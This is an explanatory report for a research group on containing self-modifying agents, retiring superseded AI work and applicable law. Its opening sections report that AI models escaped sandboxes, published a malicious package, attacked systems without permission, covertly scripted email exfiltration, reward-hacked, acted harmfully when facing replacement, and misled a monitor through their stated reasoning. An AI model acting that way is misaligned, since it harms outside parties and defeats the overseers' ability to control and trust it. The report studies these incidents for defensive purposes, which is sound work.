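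By September, however, Anthropic had concluded that its models had also behaved badly. It had at first accepted Mythos 5's repeated statements that the internet was simulated. Researchers later showed each piece of evidence from the run individually to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

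The researchers also replayed the run from just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the malicious package. When they added evidence that the internet was real, the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The model still went ahead about 45% of the time, much the same as without the added evidence. It abandoned its original route to publishing the package only when they added an explicit statement that the site was on the public internet.

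Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but assumed it had permission to attack. In replays, it interacted with the company's system about 69% of the time. This fell to 23% when the researchers added a notice that access was not permitted, and to zero when a message from the operator prohibited access. A clear list of permitted targets might therefore have prevented this incident, even with the internet connection open.

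Models also acted differently in the same simulated exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Operational factors alone can't explain that difference. The percentages themselves are less informative, because the test was designed to provoke bad behaviour and the models were right when they concluded that it was simulated.

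Evidence also suggests that training contributed. OpenAI found that its models sometimes earned rewards in training by cheating or by tampering with their surroundings, and that both became more common during training runs that contributed to the model behind most of the July attack. To test this kind of effect, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on flawed tasks that rewarded cheating. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, that model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of Anthropic's eight production models did.

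In the final training of Mythos 5, Anthropic left out some exercises that teach a model to accept failure, partly because it feared they made the model lazy. It now calls this a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour, although it has not found a single root cause.

In November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The case didn't depend on a gap in a sandbox. OpenAI suspects that training the model to resist malicious instructions may have contributed, but is uncertain.

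The operational errors let the models reach strangers' computers, but the attacks happened because of how the models behaved. For a small group, containment is still the better place to start, because the group can change its own network but usually can't retrain a commercial model. It can choose which model to use, though, and models differ enough that this choice belongs in its safety planning.

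### What carries over to self-modifying experiments

A gap in containment can affect an experiment even after somebody closes it. The OpenAI model behind most of the July attack was trained while agents could exchange messages and reach the internet through the package service. After OpenAI rebuilt the service, agents using that model found a new way to exchange messages. A self-modifying experiment could preserve such behaviour more directly, because a version that finds answers online will score well and may become the parent of later versions. The Darwin Gödel Machine's deletion of its own markers shows that a search can favour such shortcuts. If the Whittle group found that its sandbox had been open since round 15, it would need to close the gap and restart from round 14. OpenAI took a similar precaution when it shut down the model involved and the models derived from it.

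On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model regained administrator control using keys and code they found in the package service, where earlier agents had left them. Starting each run in a fresh sandbox is therefore not enough if the sandboxes share a service where agents can save files.

Agents have also tried to break containment outside hacking exercises. One of OpenAI's agents first tried to break through the package service in May, while working on a spreadsheet task that required files it couldn't reach. Anthropic simulated ordinary programming work in which the task was impossible without probing or breaking the sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs and Opus 5 in 15%, while Mythos 5.1 never did.

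Impossible tasks also featured in the July attack. The 198 ExploitGym tasks that no model had ever solved were 22% of all 898 tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed in their messages. The Whittle group should check that each of its 100 tasks has a solution and give the agent a working way to give up. Anthropic replayed its internal research model's run with a command for ending an impossible task without penalty. In every replay, the model used the command within four turns of losing its target.

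An agent's reasoning can mislead a monitor that reads it. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5 kept writing that the internet was simulated. When researchers hid that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. A group that uses a model to check its logs should therefore also have it judge the agent's actions without seeing the agent's reasoning.

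### What a clean record can show

Anthropic's first search found six affected runs in roughly 141,000, or about one in 23,500. This isn't a general escape rate, because four of the six runs were attempts at the same exercise and the search missed at least one other case. The rate also depends heavily on which records are counted. Dividing the final total of seven runs by the 481 million records in the wider search gives one in 69 million, but many of those records came from work with little opportunity for a similar attack.

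The first figure does show how rare a serious failure can be, and therefore how easily a small experiment could miss it. Suppose each run has the same chance p of an escape, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no escapes in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound on p is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring. For 80 runs,

(1 − p)⁸⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/80) ≈ 0.037.

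At this level of confidence, 80 clean runs therefore rule out only escape rates above about 3.7%. A much lower escape rate would usually produce a clean record.

| True chance of an escape in each run | Chance that 80 runs are all clean |
|---|---|
| 1 in 23,500 | 99.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 92% |
| 1 in 100 | 45% |
| 3.7 in 100 | 5% |

Bringing the upper bound down to one in 23,500 would take about 70,000 clean runs. Whittle's 40 rounds would give an upper bound of 7.2%, which is still too optimistic because the rounds weren't independent. Each version inherited most of its code from an earlier one, so 40 clean rounds may reflect only one cautious way of working that was passed down. If the whole experiment counts as a single independent trial, the same formula gives an upper bound of 95%.

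A record can also look clean because nobody noticed the failures. If the group's monitoring would catch only half of all escapes, the upper bound on the escape rate for 80 independent runs rises from 3.7% to about 7.4%. The Whittle group has read the logs from only ten of its 40 rounds, so it can't yet say that the other 30 were clean.

Finally, a record built on earlier models may not apply to a new one. In a post about models that work for long periods, OpenAI describes an agent that was told to share its results only on the company's internal chat. Participants in the benchmark were instructed to post on GitHub, so the agent spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox and then posted on GitHub. Earlier models had faced the same obstacle and given up, so researchers who had tested only those models would have seen no escapes even though the sandbox was flawed.

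If the Whittle group switches to a newer commercial model, it should therefore treat its containment as untested. Another 40 ordinary rounds would add little evidence. The group would be more likely to find a hole by spending a few days deliberately trying to break out, with the new model's help and inside a second sandbox.

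## How should superseded work be archived or withdrawn?

Once the Whittle group has published its better agent, it could leave Whittle's page alone, add a warning or take everything down. An unchanged page would mislead newcomers, but if the group removed everything, people who built on Whittle would lose what they rely on and readers couldn't check the paper against it. The usual compromise is deprecation, a public notice that people should no longer use an artefact, with the reason and any replacement.

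### Four reasons to retire a prototype

How a group should retire work depends on why the work is being retired. The group has to decide separately what to do about the files, the warning and the record, which is the page that lists the title, authors, dates and versions.

| Reason | Files | Record | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something better has replaced it | Keep public | Keep public, with a link to the replacement | Say what the replacement does differently |
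| Nobody maintains it | Keep public but closed to changes | Keep public | Give the date when repairs stopped, and any known security flaws |
| It is wrong | Usually keep public, but stop offering it by default | Keep public, with a correction | Say which results the error affects |
| It is harmful | Remove, and seal a copy if that is lawful and useful | Keep public, without the harmful details | Tell people what to do with their copies |

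Work that turns out to be wrong is worth keeping because other people's results may depend on the error. If Whittle's scoring program had counted crashed tests as passes, anyone who had borrowed it would need the faulty version to work out how far off their own scores were. Such work is probably also the most tempting to delete, because the files are embarrassing.

A project can also move from one row to another. For example, unmaintained software becomes harmful if someone finds a serious security flaw that nobody will fix, so a group that stops maintaining its work should still leave a way to change the warning.

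### Identifiers for old versions

A link in a paper often leads to a repository's current contents, which may have changed since the experiment. Archives solve this by giving each version its own identifier. Zenodo, a research archive run by the physics laboratory CERN, gives each software deposit a digital object identifier (DOI), a permanent code that leads to the deposit's page. Each later version gets its own DOI, and one additional DOI always leads to the newest version. The Whittle paper should cite the DOI for release 1, because a reader who followed the newest-version DOI after an update might find code that produces a different score.

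DataCite, which registers DOIs for research data and software, lets depositors record how one item relates to another. A corrected release of Whittle would be marked "IsNewVersionOf" release 1. The group's next agent has a different design, so "IsObsoletedBy" would better describe Whittle's relation to it. Catalogues and search tools can read these relations, but somebody with a saved copy of the paper won't see them.

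Software Heritage, a public archive of source code, calculates its identifiers from the code itself. Identical copies have the same identifier, and changing a single character produces a different one. If the original site closes, a researcher can still check that a copy from a stranger's computer matches the code behind the paper. A DOI alone doesn't allow this check. But Software Heritage saves a project's history as well as its latest files. If the Whittle group made its old repository public so that Software Heritage could copy it, the archive would also preserve the old cloud key.

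### What hosting platforms offer

Most people will look for Whittle on the site where they first found it, and each kind of site marks old work differently. The table includes arXiv, where AI researchers post papers before or instead of publishing them in a journal.

| Site | What the owner can do | What a visitor sees | What still works |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Make the repository read-only | A banner saying that the owner has archived it | Downloading and copying the code |
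| Hugging Face | Name a newer model in the old model's card | A link to the newer model | Programs that download the old model by name |
| PyPI | "Yank" a package version | A mark on that version, with a reason if the owner gives one | Installing it by asking for that exact version |
| arXiv | Withdraw a paper | A new version of the page that explains the withdrawal | Reading the earlier versions |

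Yanking works well for a version with a bug. Installers skip the yanked version when they choose one for a new user, but projects that already depend on that exact version keep working. Because yanking leaves the version available, the owner should instead delete a version that contains malware or a leaked secret.

Withdrawing a paper from arXiv works well when the paper is mistaken, since readers can see both the error and the retraction, but it does little when the paper is hazardous, because the earlier version normally remains available. Hugging Face's link helps people who visit the page, but a script that downloads the same model automatically will probably continue to do so.

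### Copies that outlive a withdrawal

In 2020 the creators of 80 Million Tiny Images, a dataset from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, permanently withdrew it. They had collected the images automatically using nouns from WordNet, a database of English words, and some of the categories were derogatory. They said manual inspection could not remove everything offensive because the dataset was too large and the images, at 32 by 32 pixels, were too small (TNW, 2020). They asked people to stop using the dataset and delete their copies.

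The creators could take down their own copy but had no practical way to enforce the request. Part of the dataset also survives in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two smaller collections that other researchers had drawn from it. Both are still standard for teaching and testing image recognition, and their users may never have heard of the larger dataset. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) warns that deprecated datasets remain in use, even in peer-reviewed papers.

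LAION-5B is a more serious case, and LAION, the nonprofit that made it, did more about the existing copies. The dataset contained about 5.8 billion links to images on the public web, each with a text description. On 19 December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that 1,008 of the links led to known or likely child sexual abuse material. LAION (2024) took down every accessible copy and derivative it knew of, and urged users to delete theirs or remove the suspect links.

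LAION then had to find the links without opening them. It had already calculated a hash, a short fingerprint of a file, for each image in the dataset. Child-protection organisations supplied about 16 million hashes of known abuse images and links, and LAION removed every entry that matched. It found 2,236 matches, including Stanford's 1,008. LAION calls this an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead, but the count excludes any material that the organisations didn't already know about.

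In August 2024 LAION released a cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B, to people who gave their affiliation and agreed to use it for research. It urged anyone who still had the old dataset to switch, or to compare the two and delete whatever was missing from the new one. As with a rewritten code history, such a comparison can expose what the owner removed. LAION reduced this risk by also removing millions of irrelevant entries, which hide the 2,236 matches. The less strictly filtered version of Re-LAION-5B leaves out about 65 million entries.

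LAION complains that it learned of the findings from a journalist only a day before Stanford published them, although Stanford had known about the problem for weeks or months. With earlier notice, LAION could have closed its own downloads sooner, though it couldn't have recalled the copies people already had. That seems a good enough reason to follow the computer security custom of warning the maintainer first.

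Cleaning a dataset also doesn't change models already trained on it. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* quotes David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, as saying that the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models". An older version of the image generator Stable Diffusion, which Stanford had identified as the most popular model for explicit images, remained easily accessible until Runway ML removed it that same week, eight months after LAION had withdrawn the data. People who had already downloaded the model could keep using it.

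### A procedure for withdrawing datasets

In 2022 Luccioni and colleagues proposed a framework for deprecating datasets, which San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025), in *Deprecating Benchmarks*, later built on. It has six parts:

1. **Risk.** The creators explain why they are withdrawing the dataset and what harm further use could do.
2. **Mitigation.** They plan how to limit the impact. LAION's cleaned dataset and its method for repairing old copies are good examples.
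3. **Appeals.** People who disagree with the decision have a way to contest it.
4. **Timeline.** Users know when each step will happen. A dataset that endangers people should come down at once, while one with outdated labels can stay up while users switch.
5. **Rules for afterwards.** The creators decide who may still use the dataset, for example to study what went wrong with it.
6. **Publication checks.** Conferences and journals check whether new papers rely on deprecated data.

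Luccioni and colleagues also want a central repository that records deprecated datasets. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* suggests that existing repositories could do part of this work. A dataset's creators would submit a standard report, and the repository would keep a page at the dataset's DOI with the report and the original description. Anyone who followed an old citation would then learn that the dataset was deprecated, even after the data had been removed.

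The publication checks are probably the most useful part, because they affect people who never return to the dataset's page. They would have little effect on companies that train models without publishing papers. A check for the name "80 Million Tiny Images" would also miss a paper that used CIFAR-10, so the central record needs to list the datasets derived from each one.

### Benchmarks expire

A benchmark can become useless even if its questions stay the same. San Joaquin and colleagues give seven signs of this. Scores may be too close to the maximum to distinguish good models from better ones, or models may have memorised the answers. The mix of questions may reward guessing. Too many answers may be wrong, as in the virology section of MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, where reviewers found errors in 57% of the questions they analysed. The task may no longer matter, the assumptions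 behind it may no longer hold, or the meanings of its terms may have changed.

San Joaquin and colleagues would repair some of these faults instead of retiring the benchmark, by removing leaked questions or rebalancing a biased set and then issuing a new version. They would normally retire the whole benchmark if its task had become irrelevant. They set no numerical thresholds and compare their criteria to case law, so two careful reviewers could disagree about the same benchmark.

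They also doubt that AI companies will retire benchmarks voluntarily, because a company has little reason to drop a test on which its own models do well. They therefore want governments, industry bodies or public-interest groups to be able to publish lists of deprecated benchmarks, with a right of appeal for the developers. These lists would also cover benchmarks whose creators have moved on.

#### SWE-bench Verified

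San Joaquin and colleagues illustrated their framework with a partly fictional deprecation of SWE-bench. In February 2026, OpenAI actually stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that it had released in August 2024 after experts screened out faulty ones. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to limitations of the models.

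OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Often the tests required a detail that the problem description never mentioned. For example, the tests for one problem accepted only solutions containing a function called `get_annotation`, although there were many other correct ways to solve it.

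These 82 problems are 16.4% of the full set. OpenAI describes them as extremely difficult or impossible to solve, even for the best model or person. If they were all impossible and every other problem was sound, a perfect programmer would score

(500 − 82) / 500 = 83.6%,

less than three points above the best score at the time. The true ceiling is uncertain because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 problems. But a model that scored well above 83.6% might owe part of its success to having seen the answers.

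OpenAI also found evidence of that. It had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each problem. Each model reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some problems. GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks and then reviewed the published examples by hand. The test shows that all three models had seen some of the problems, but it does not measure how much this raised their scores.

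OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, and later in 2026 it also audited that benchmark. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the 731 broken, and experienced engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and retracted its recommendation.

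The retraction makes it harder to accuse OpenAI of dropping tests only when the results stop being flattering, since the best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It also shows that a deprecation notice can go out of date. Someone who finds only the February post could still adopt SWE-bench Pro, so the notice, like the artefact, needs a link to later corrections.

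Epoch AI, a research institute, still shows the benchmark *SWE-bench Verified* on its website, but labels it "Flawed" and explains that its own tests use only 484 of the 500 problems. This is better than withdrawing the old problems, which would have made earlier results harder to interpret.

Old results also need different corrections. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine's gain on SWE-bench Verified is a difference between two agents that used the same model. Memorised answers could have raised both agents' scores, so the final score of 50.0% is harder to trust than the gain. They are also less likely to explain this gain than they would be to explain a difference between two models.

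### What happens to retired models

A company can retire a model but keep its weights. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to preserving the weights of every publicly released model, and of future models with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Serving a model to the public costs much more than storing it, and Anthropic says that the cost of serving rises roughly in line with the number of models it offers.

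Anthropic gives four reasons for the policy. Some users prefer an older model, and researchers want to compare old models with new ones. In tests, some Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other way to object, so Anthropic hopes gentler retirement will make this less likely. Its most speculative reason is that models might have interests of their own. Anthropic also interviews each model before retirement and stores the transcript with the weights, though it doesn't promise to act on the model's preferences.

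Preserving a retired model doesn't give outsiders access to it. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page acknowledges that researchers lose the use of retired models for continuing and comparative studies. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger thezvi praised the promise to preserve weights as more than he had seen from other laboratories, but wanted practical ways to keep some access open. Anthropic has so far made an exception for one retired model, Claude Opus 3. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company retired the model on 5 January 2026 but still offers it to paying users, and to developers on request. It has not promised to do the same for other models.

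Once a provider retires a commercial model, nobody outside the company can repeat experiments with prototypes that run on it, even if the code is archived. When this happens to Whittle's model, the edited logs will be the best remaining evidence of what Whittle did, which is a good reason for the group to archive them with the code.

#### OpenAI's internal prototype

OpenAI had a more urgent reason to retire the research prototype that carried out most of the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face. The model was never intended for release. OpenAI (2026) announced on 28 July that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and removed its researchers' access to it.

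OpenAI's technical report describes withdrawing the prototype in several steps. By 23 July, staff had reported that every job using that family of models was shut down, and had locked the weights. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the prototype and the models derived from it. On 29 July, the day after the announcement, it shut down another checkpoint (a copy of a model saved during training) that had seen little use. It moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage, deleted the original copies and began changing the encryption keys.

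The stray checkpoint posed the same problem LAION had, on a smaller scale. OpenAI controlled all the computers involved and still took almost a week to find it. A group that wants to be able to withdraw a model should therefore record each copy when making it, because a search after an emergency may miss one.

OpenAI and Anthropic both kept weights, but for different reasons. Anthropic wants to be able to offer a model again, while OpenAI wanted to prevent anyone from running a dangerous one without permission. Anthropic's promise to keep weights might not cover a model like OpenAI's prototype, because use by a small number of staff may not count as "significant internal use". The promise may therefore exclude the models that future investigators most need to examine.

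### Keeping evidence without keeping access open

Deleting a harmful artefact is the surest way to prevent further use, but it can also destroy what investigators need to find out what went wrong. When Anthropic investigated its models' attacks on outside organisations, it replayed the runs with small changes to see what would have stopped the attacks, which it could not have done without the models. OpenAI's agents had left files in an outside account, and its staff preserved them while removing them from public view. If the staff had deleted everything, including the Hugging Face passwords, they might have taken longer to discover that OpenAI was responsible.

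Somebody could steal the contents of a sealed archive, and a company that holds the only copy can refuse to let its critics see it. Some material clearly should not be kept, even in a sealed archive. Nobody needs to keep abuse images to show that LAION-5B linked to them, because the hashes are enough. Personal data from people who want it deleted is also a poor candidate for a permanent archive.

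For a dangerous model or agent, the group can reduce the conflict by keeping the work without publishing it. It encrypts one copy, deletes the others and splits the key between two named people so that neither can open the archive alone. It logs each use and sets a date for deciding whether to keep the copy. An outside investigator can examine the material under supervision, much as approved researchers would examine the Toronto team's worm.

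The group should also publish a hash of the sealed file on the day it closes the archive. Readers learn nothing useful about a large file from its hash. If an investigator opens the file three years later and calculates the same hash, nobody has altered it since. The check can't show that the file was complete when the group sealed it, so for serious incidents an outsider should be present when the group makes the copy.

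All this would be excessive for most prototypes, but it makes sense when the artefact is evidence in a dispute or investigation, or when a withheld result depends on it. Whittle's final agent and its 100 hidden tasks meet the last condition, because the published score of 45 depends on both.

### A deprecation notice for Whittle

Suppose the group has also discovered the search-tool flaw from round 8. Whittle has then been replaced, has lost its maintainers and has a fault that could expose private files. The group should keep the starting agent public and remove the code for the round 8 change from the download. Its notice could read:

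> **Please do not start new work with Whittle, release 1.** We deprecated it on 1 June 2027 because we have replaced it with a new agent, Adze, and will no longer fix faults in Whittle, including security flaws. In round 8, Whittle changed its search tool so that the tool could read files outside the project folder. The starting agent does not have this flaw, but every version that includes the round 8 change does, unless somebody has repaired it. **If you have a copy, please search it for the change**, using the description in the security note, and remove the change. If you have published a version that includes it, please warn your users. We have found no error in the scores of 30 and 45, which come from one experiment. Adze solved 56 of the same 100 tasks but uses a newer commercial model, so the difference does not measure the benefit of its design. The provider will retire Whittle's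 model on 30 September 2027, after which nobody will be able to repeat our experiment exactly. The paper, the starting agent and the edited logs remain public at the DOI for release 1.1, which omits the code for the round 8 change. The university archive holds encrypted copies of the final agent and the 100 tasks. We have published their hashes, and researchers can apply to examine the copies. The university will decide by 1 June 2032 whether to keep, publish or delete them. Please send questions to the university's research software office, which will answer them after the project's staff have left.

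The group should post the notice before making the repository read-only, because afterwards nobody can edit the page without reopening the repository. The group should also yank any installable package of release 1, link the old and new DOIs, and add the notice to the paper's page. It should write to people who have published their own versions of Whittle. GitHub shows the owner a list of forks, and a short search for papers that cite Whittle will find some other users. Anyone who downloaded the code without leaving a public trace will learn about the flaw only if they return to the page.

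## Which rules and laws apply to a research release?

The Whittle group wrote its notices and sealed its archive voluntarily. Several outside bodies can impose requirements, but each can do so only at certain points.

| Who | When it can act | Strongest sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Funder | Before the work starts, through the terms of the grant | Withholding money |
| University ethics board | Before a study with human participants | Refusing approval |
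| Conference | When authors submit a paper, and afterwards | Rejecting the paper or revoking its publication |
| European Union | When a system or model reaches the market or enters use | A fine of up to €35 million |
| California | When a company trains, uses or releases a very large model | A penalty of up to $1 million per violation |

### Conferences

NeurIPS (2026), a leading machine-learning conference, requires a checklist of 16 questions with every paper and rejects papers without it. Authors answer each question "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and justify the answer in a sentence or two. Three of the questions matter most for a prototype.

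Authors should discuss their assumptions and limitations, and say if they ran only a few tests. Reviewers have instructions not to penalise honesty about limitations. Authors may answer "no" to the question about code and data, and reviewers can't reject a paper merely for lacking code unless the code is central, as it would be for a new benchmark. The authors must still offer some reasonable way to reproduce or verify the result. Authors who release something with a high risk of misuse should describe their safeguards, such as usage guidelines, restricted access or safety filters.

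The Whittle group could therefore withhold its final agent and still get its paper accepted. Its original claim that the agent improved without human help would have been a bigger problem, because the group also has to answer a question about whether the paper's claims match its results. The group could also let reviewers see the final agent and the hidden tasks, since NeurIPS requires reviewers to keep submitted code and data confidential. The reviewers would be the first outsiders able to check the score of 45, although the rules don't require them to look at supplementary material.

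NeurIPS reviewers can refer a paper to ethics reviewers, who comment on it but cannot reject it. The programme chairs can reject it on ethical grounds in extreme cases. If authors break the conference's code of ethics, NeurIPS can revoke the paper's publication, inform their universities and restrict their future submissions. Under the code, authors should not use datasets that their creators have withdrawn, except for audits or criticism. This rule is similar to the publication check that Luccioni and colleagues proposed.

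These sanctions affect the paper, not the software. NeurIPS allows authors to post preprints, so a group can put its paper and code online months before reviewers see them.

USENIX, an association that runs computing conferences, has repeatedly changed the ethics rules for its security conference. *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, by Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, reports that the conference made ethics sections compulsory in 2025 and rejected over 20% of submissions in the first cycle, mainly because the section was missing. For 2026, USENIX also asked authors to attest that their research and their plans after publication were ethical. USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026) makes the ethics appendix optional again for 2027, though the chairs may still reject a paper on ethical grounds.

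An "open science" appendix remains compulsory, in which authors must list their artefacts and explain how to get them or why they can't provide them. USENIX accepts licensing restrictions, possible use by attackers and harm to study subjects as reasons to keep something private, but it wants reviewers to see the private material if at all possible. A paper is accepted only if its authors publish everything that can be public, and a committee checks that the link works.

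This would suit a paper like the Toronto worm study. Reviewers could examine the worm's code in confidence while the public version of the appendix explained why the code was missing.

### Universities and funders

Universities usually review research through an ethics board, which American universities call an institutional review board (IRB). These boards exist to protect the people researchers study. Whittle's experiment had no human participants, so a board might reasonably decide there was nothing to review.

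The board would probably want to give approval before the Whittle group tested its safety notice on 40 programmers, yet it might have no say over the release of an agent that strangers could use to attack other people's computers.

Even a board that wanted to consider such risks might struggle to assess them. Hantke and colleagues cite earlier work on boards' lack of technical expertise, and the researchers they interviewed pointed out that many countries have no such boards. According to the template for CCS, another security conference, board approval is "neither strictly necessary nor always sufficient" to show that research was ethical.

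Two security conferences set up their own ethics committees in 2022, after a scandal over a paper that a leading conference had accepted the year before. Researchers at the University of Minnesota had deliberately submitted flawed code to the Linux operating system without its maintainers' consent. The committees' members understand the technology, but they see a paper only after the experiment is over. Hantke and colleagues describe two proposals for earlier review: registering studies in advance and sharing review boards among institutions.

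A funder can act earlier than any of these bodies because researchers often need its money to begin. Grant terms vary, and some may require openness. A group that plans to withhold code should therefore read its grant agreement before it starts, in case it has already agreed to publish.

### The EU's research exemptions

The EU's AI Act can apply to researchers anywhere in the world if they make an AI system or model available in the EU. It has two exemptions for research:

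- Article 2(6) covers systems and models that somebody develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development.
- Article 2(8) covers research, testing and development before a system or model is "placed on the market" or "put into service".

Placing a system on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Putting it into service means supplying it for first use, or starting to use it oneself, for its intended purpose. A group can therefore lose the second exemption by publishing a prototype or by using it for real work.

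Lawyers and researchers disagree about whether the EU AI Act covers ordinary academic uploads. Wernick and Meding (2025), in *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices*, argue that a free download or an online demonstration could count as placing a system on the market. They read Article 2(6) as exempting the use of a system for research but possibly not its publication, because researchers can complete an investigation without uploading anything. By contrast, the developer guide *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* places many researchers, and all development outside commercial activity, beyond the Act's scope.

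The reassuring view seems to fit the definition better when a university group posts code for free without a company's involvement. It is less convincing if the group has a corporate partner, sells support or plans to start a business. Companies' own research units are even harder to classify.

Losing an exemption matters only if the Act regulates the kind of system being released. The Act's main duties concern prohibited practices, high-risk systems and general-purpose models, with some transparency duties for other systems. Whittle writes code, which isn't in itself a high-risk use, and the group didn't train a model, so publishing it would probably create few or no duties.

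Employment is on the high-risk list, so the answer changes if the group adapts Whittle to rank job applicants.

| Step | Likely position under the Act |
|---|---|
| The group tests the tool on invented applications | Both exemptions probably apply |
| A colleague uses it only to study bias in hiring | Article 2(6) probably applies |
| The group tests it on a company's real applicants | Article 2(8) does not cover the test, so the group may need a formal testing plan or a place in a regulator's supervised trial |
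| The group uploads it for anyone to use | Disputed |
| A company uses it to choose employees | Neither exemption applies |

The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout its life, document its data and design, and make it accurate and secure. As Wernick and Meding point out, a research group would have to keep doing this after publication, which is hard to do if it plans to end maintenance after six months. The maximum fine is €15 million for breaking the high-risk rules and €35 million for a prohibited practice, and universities can be fined too. These duties take effect in stages, so the group needs to check which ones apply at release.

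The exemptions don't remove other obligations. According to the Act's preamble, reproduced on the AI Act Explorer website, all research should follow recognised ethical standards and other EU law, such as the rules on personal data.

### Open-source releases and general-purpose models

The Act also exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, but Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024), a law firm's guide, calls this exception "surprisingly limited". It doesn't cover prohibited or high-risk systems, or those that interact directly with people. An open licence would therefore not exempt the hiring tool. A public chat page for Whittle could also create transparency duties that don't apply to the downloadable code.

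Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Their providers have had duties since August 2025, though providers of models on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. A provider can avoid some of the documentation duties by publishing the weights, the architecture and instructions for use under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model. It must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, according to the AI Act Explorer.

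The licence condition can conflict with safety precautions. Orrick quotes the Act's preamble as describing open-source software as something users can "freely access, use, modify and redistribute". A research-only licence, or a download that requires approval, may not meet that description, even though NeurIPS recommends these kinds of safeguard for risky releases. A group that restricts a model for safety reasons could therefore take on more paperwork than one that gives it to everybody. Whittle's MIT licence has no such restriction.

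### Unreleased models and US state law

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies to "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained or begun to train a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations (California Legislature, *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models*, 2025). A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

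Few research groups come anywhere near the first threshold. Suppose a small company has 100 processors that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. It would need

10²⁶ / (100 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁹ seconds,

or about 79 years, to reach it. A company that adapts somebody else's large model probably stays below the threshold too, because the definition refers to computing power that the developer itself has used or intends to use.

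Keeping a model private avoids only some of the law's duties. A developer must publish a report when it "deploys" a new frontier model, which means making it available to outsiders. Giving it to outsiders mainly for development or testing doesn't count as deploying it. Even without deploying a model, a large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including those from internal use, and review its safeguards before it uses a model extensively inside the company. It must also send summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use to the state, normally every three months. The public can't see these summaries, because the law exempts them from public-records requests.

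Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties. They must publish a basic report at release, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But the law's civil penalty applies only to large developers, so it is unclear how the state would enforce these duties against smaller ones.

The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. It mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Nobody has reported any such harm from the July breach of Hugging Face. The remaining category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if this reveals a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents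 were taking a hacking test, so lawyers could argue about whether the law required a report.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) compared the two states' bills and described New York's, like California's, as applying only to large frontier developers, which would exclude Whittle and most start-ups. The comparison doesn't settle whether New York's rules cover internal use, so a large laboratory's unreleased model may not be exempt.

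Developers below these thresholds may still have duties under other state laws. California already requires developers of generative AI to post information about their training data when they make a system publicly available to the state's residents. This requirement doesn't apply to a model used only inside a company.

The EU's rules on internal models are less clear. Apollo Research, which studies risks from advanced AI, reads the exemption in Article 2(8) as ending when a system is first deployed, even inside the company. On that reading, a laboratory that lets its staff use an experimental system for everyday work may lose the exemption even if it releases nothing. Apollo Research considers it uncertain how the rules apply to general-purpose models used internally.

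### Three developers compared

The table shows how these rules apply to the Whittle group, a 20-person company that sells the hiring tool, and a laboratory with a very large unreleased model and annual revenue above $500 million.

| Rules | Whittle group | Small company | Frontier laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference | Apply if it submits a paper | Apply if it submits a paper | Do not apply if it keeps the work private |
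| EU AI Act | Probably few duties or none | High-risk duties once they take effect | Uncertain while only staff use the model |
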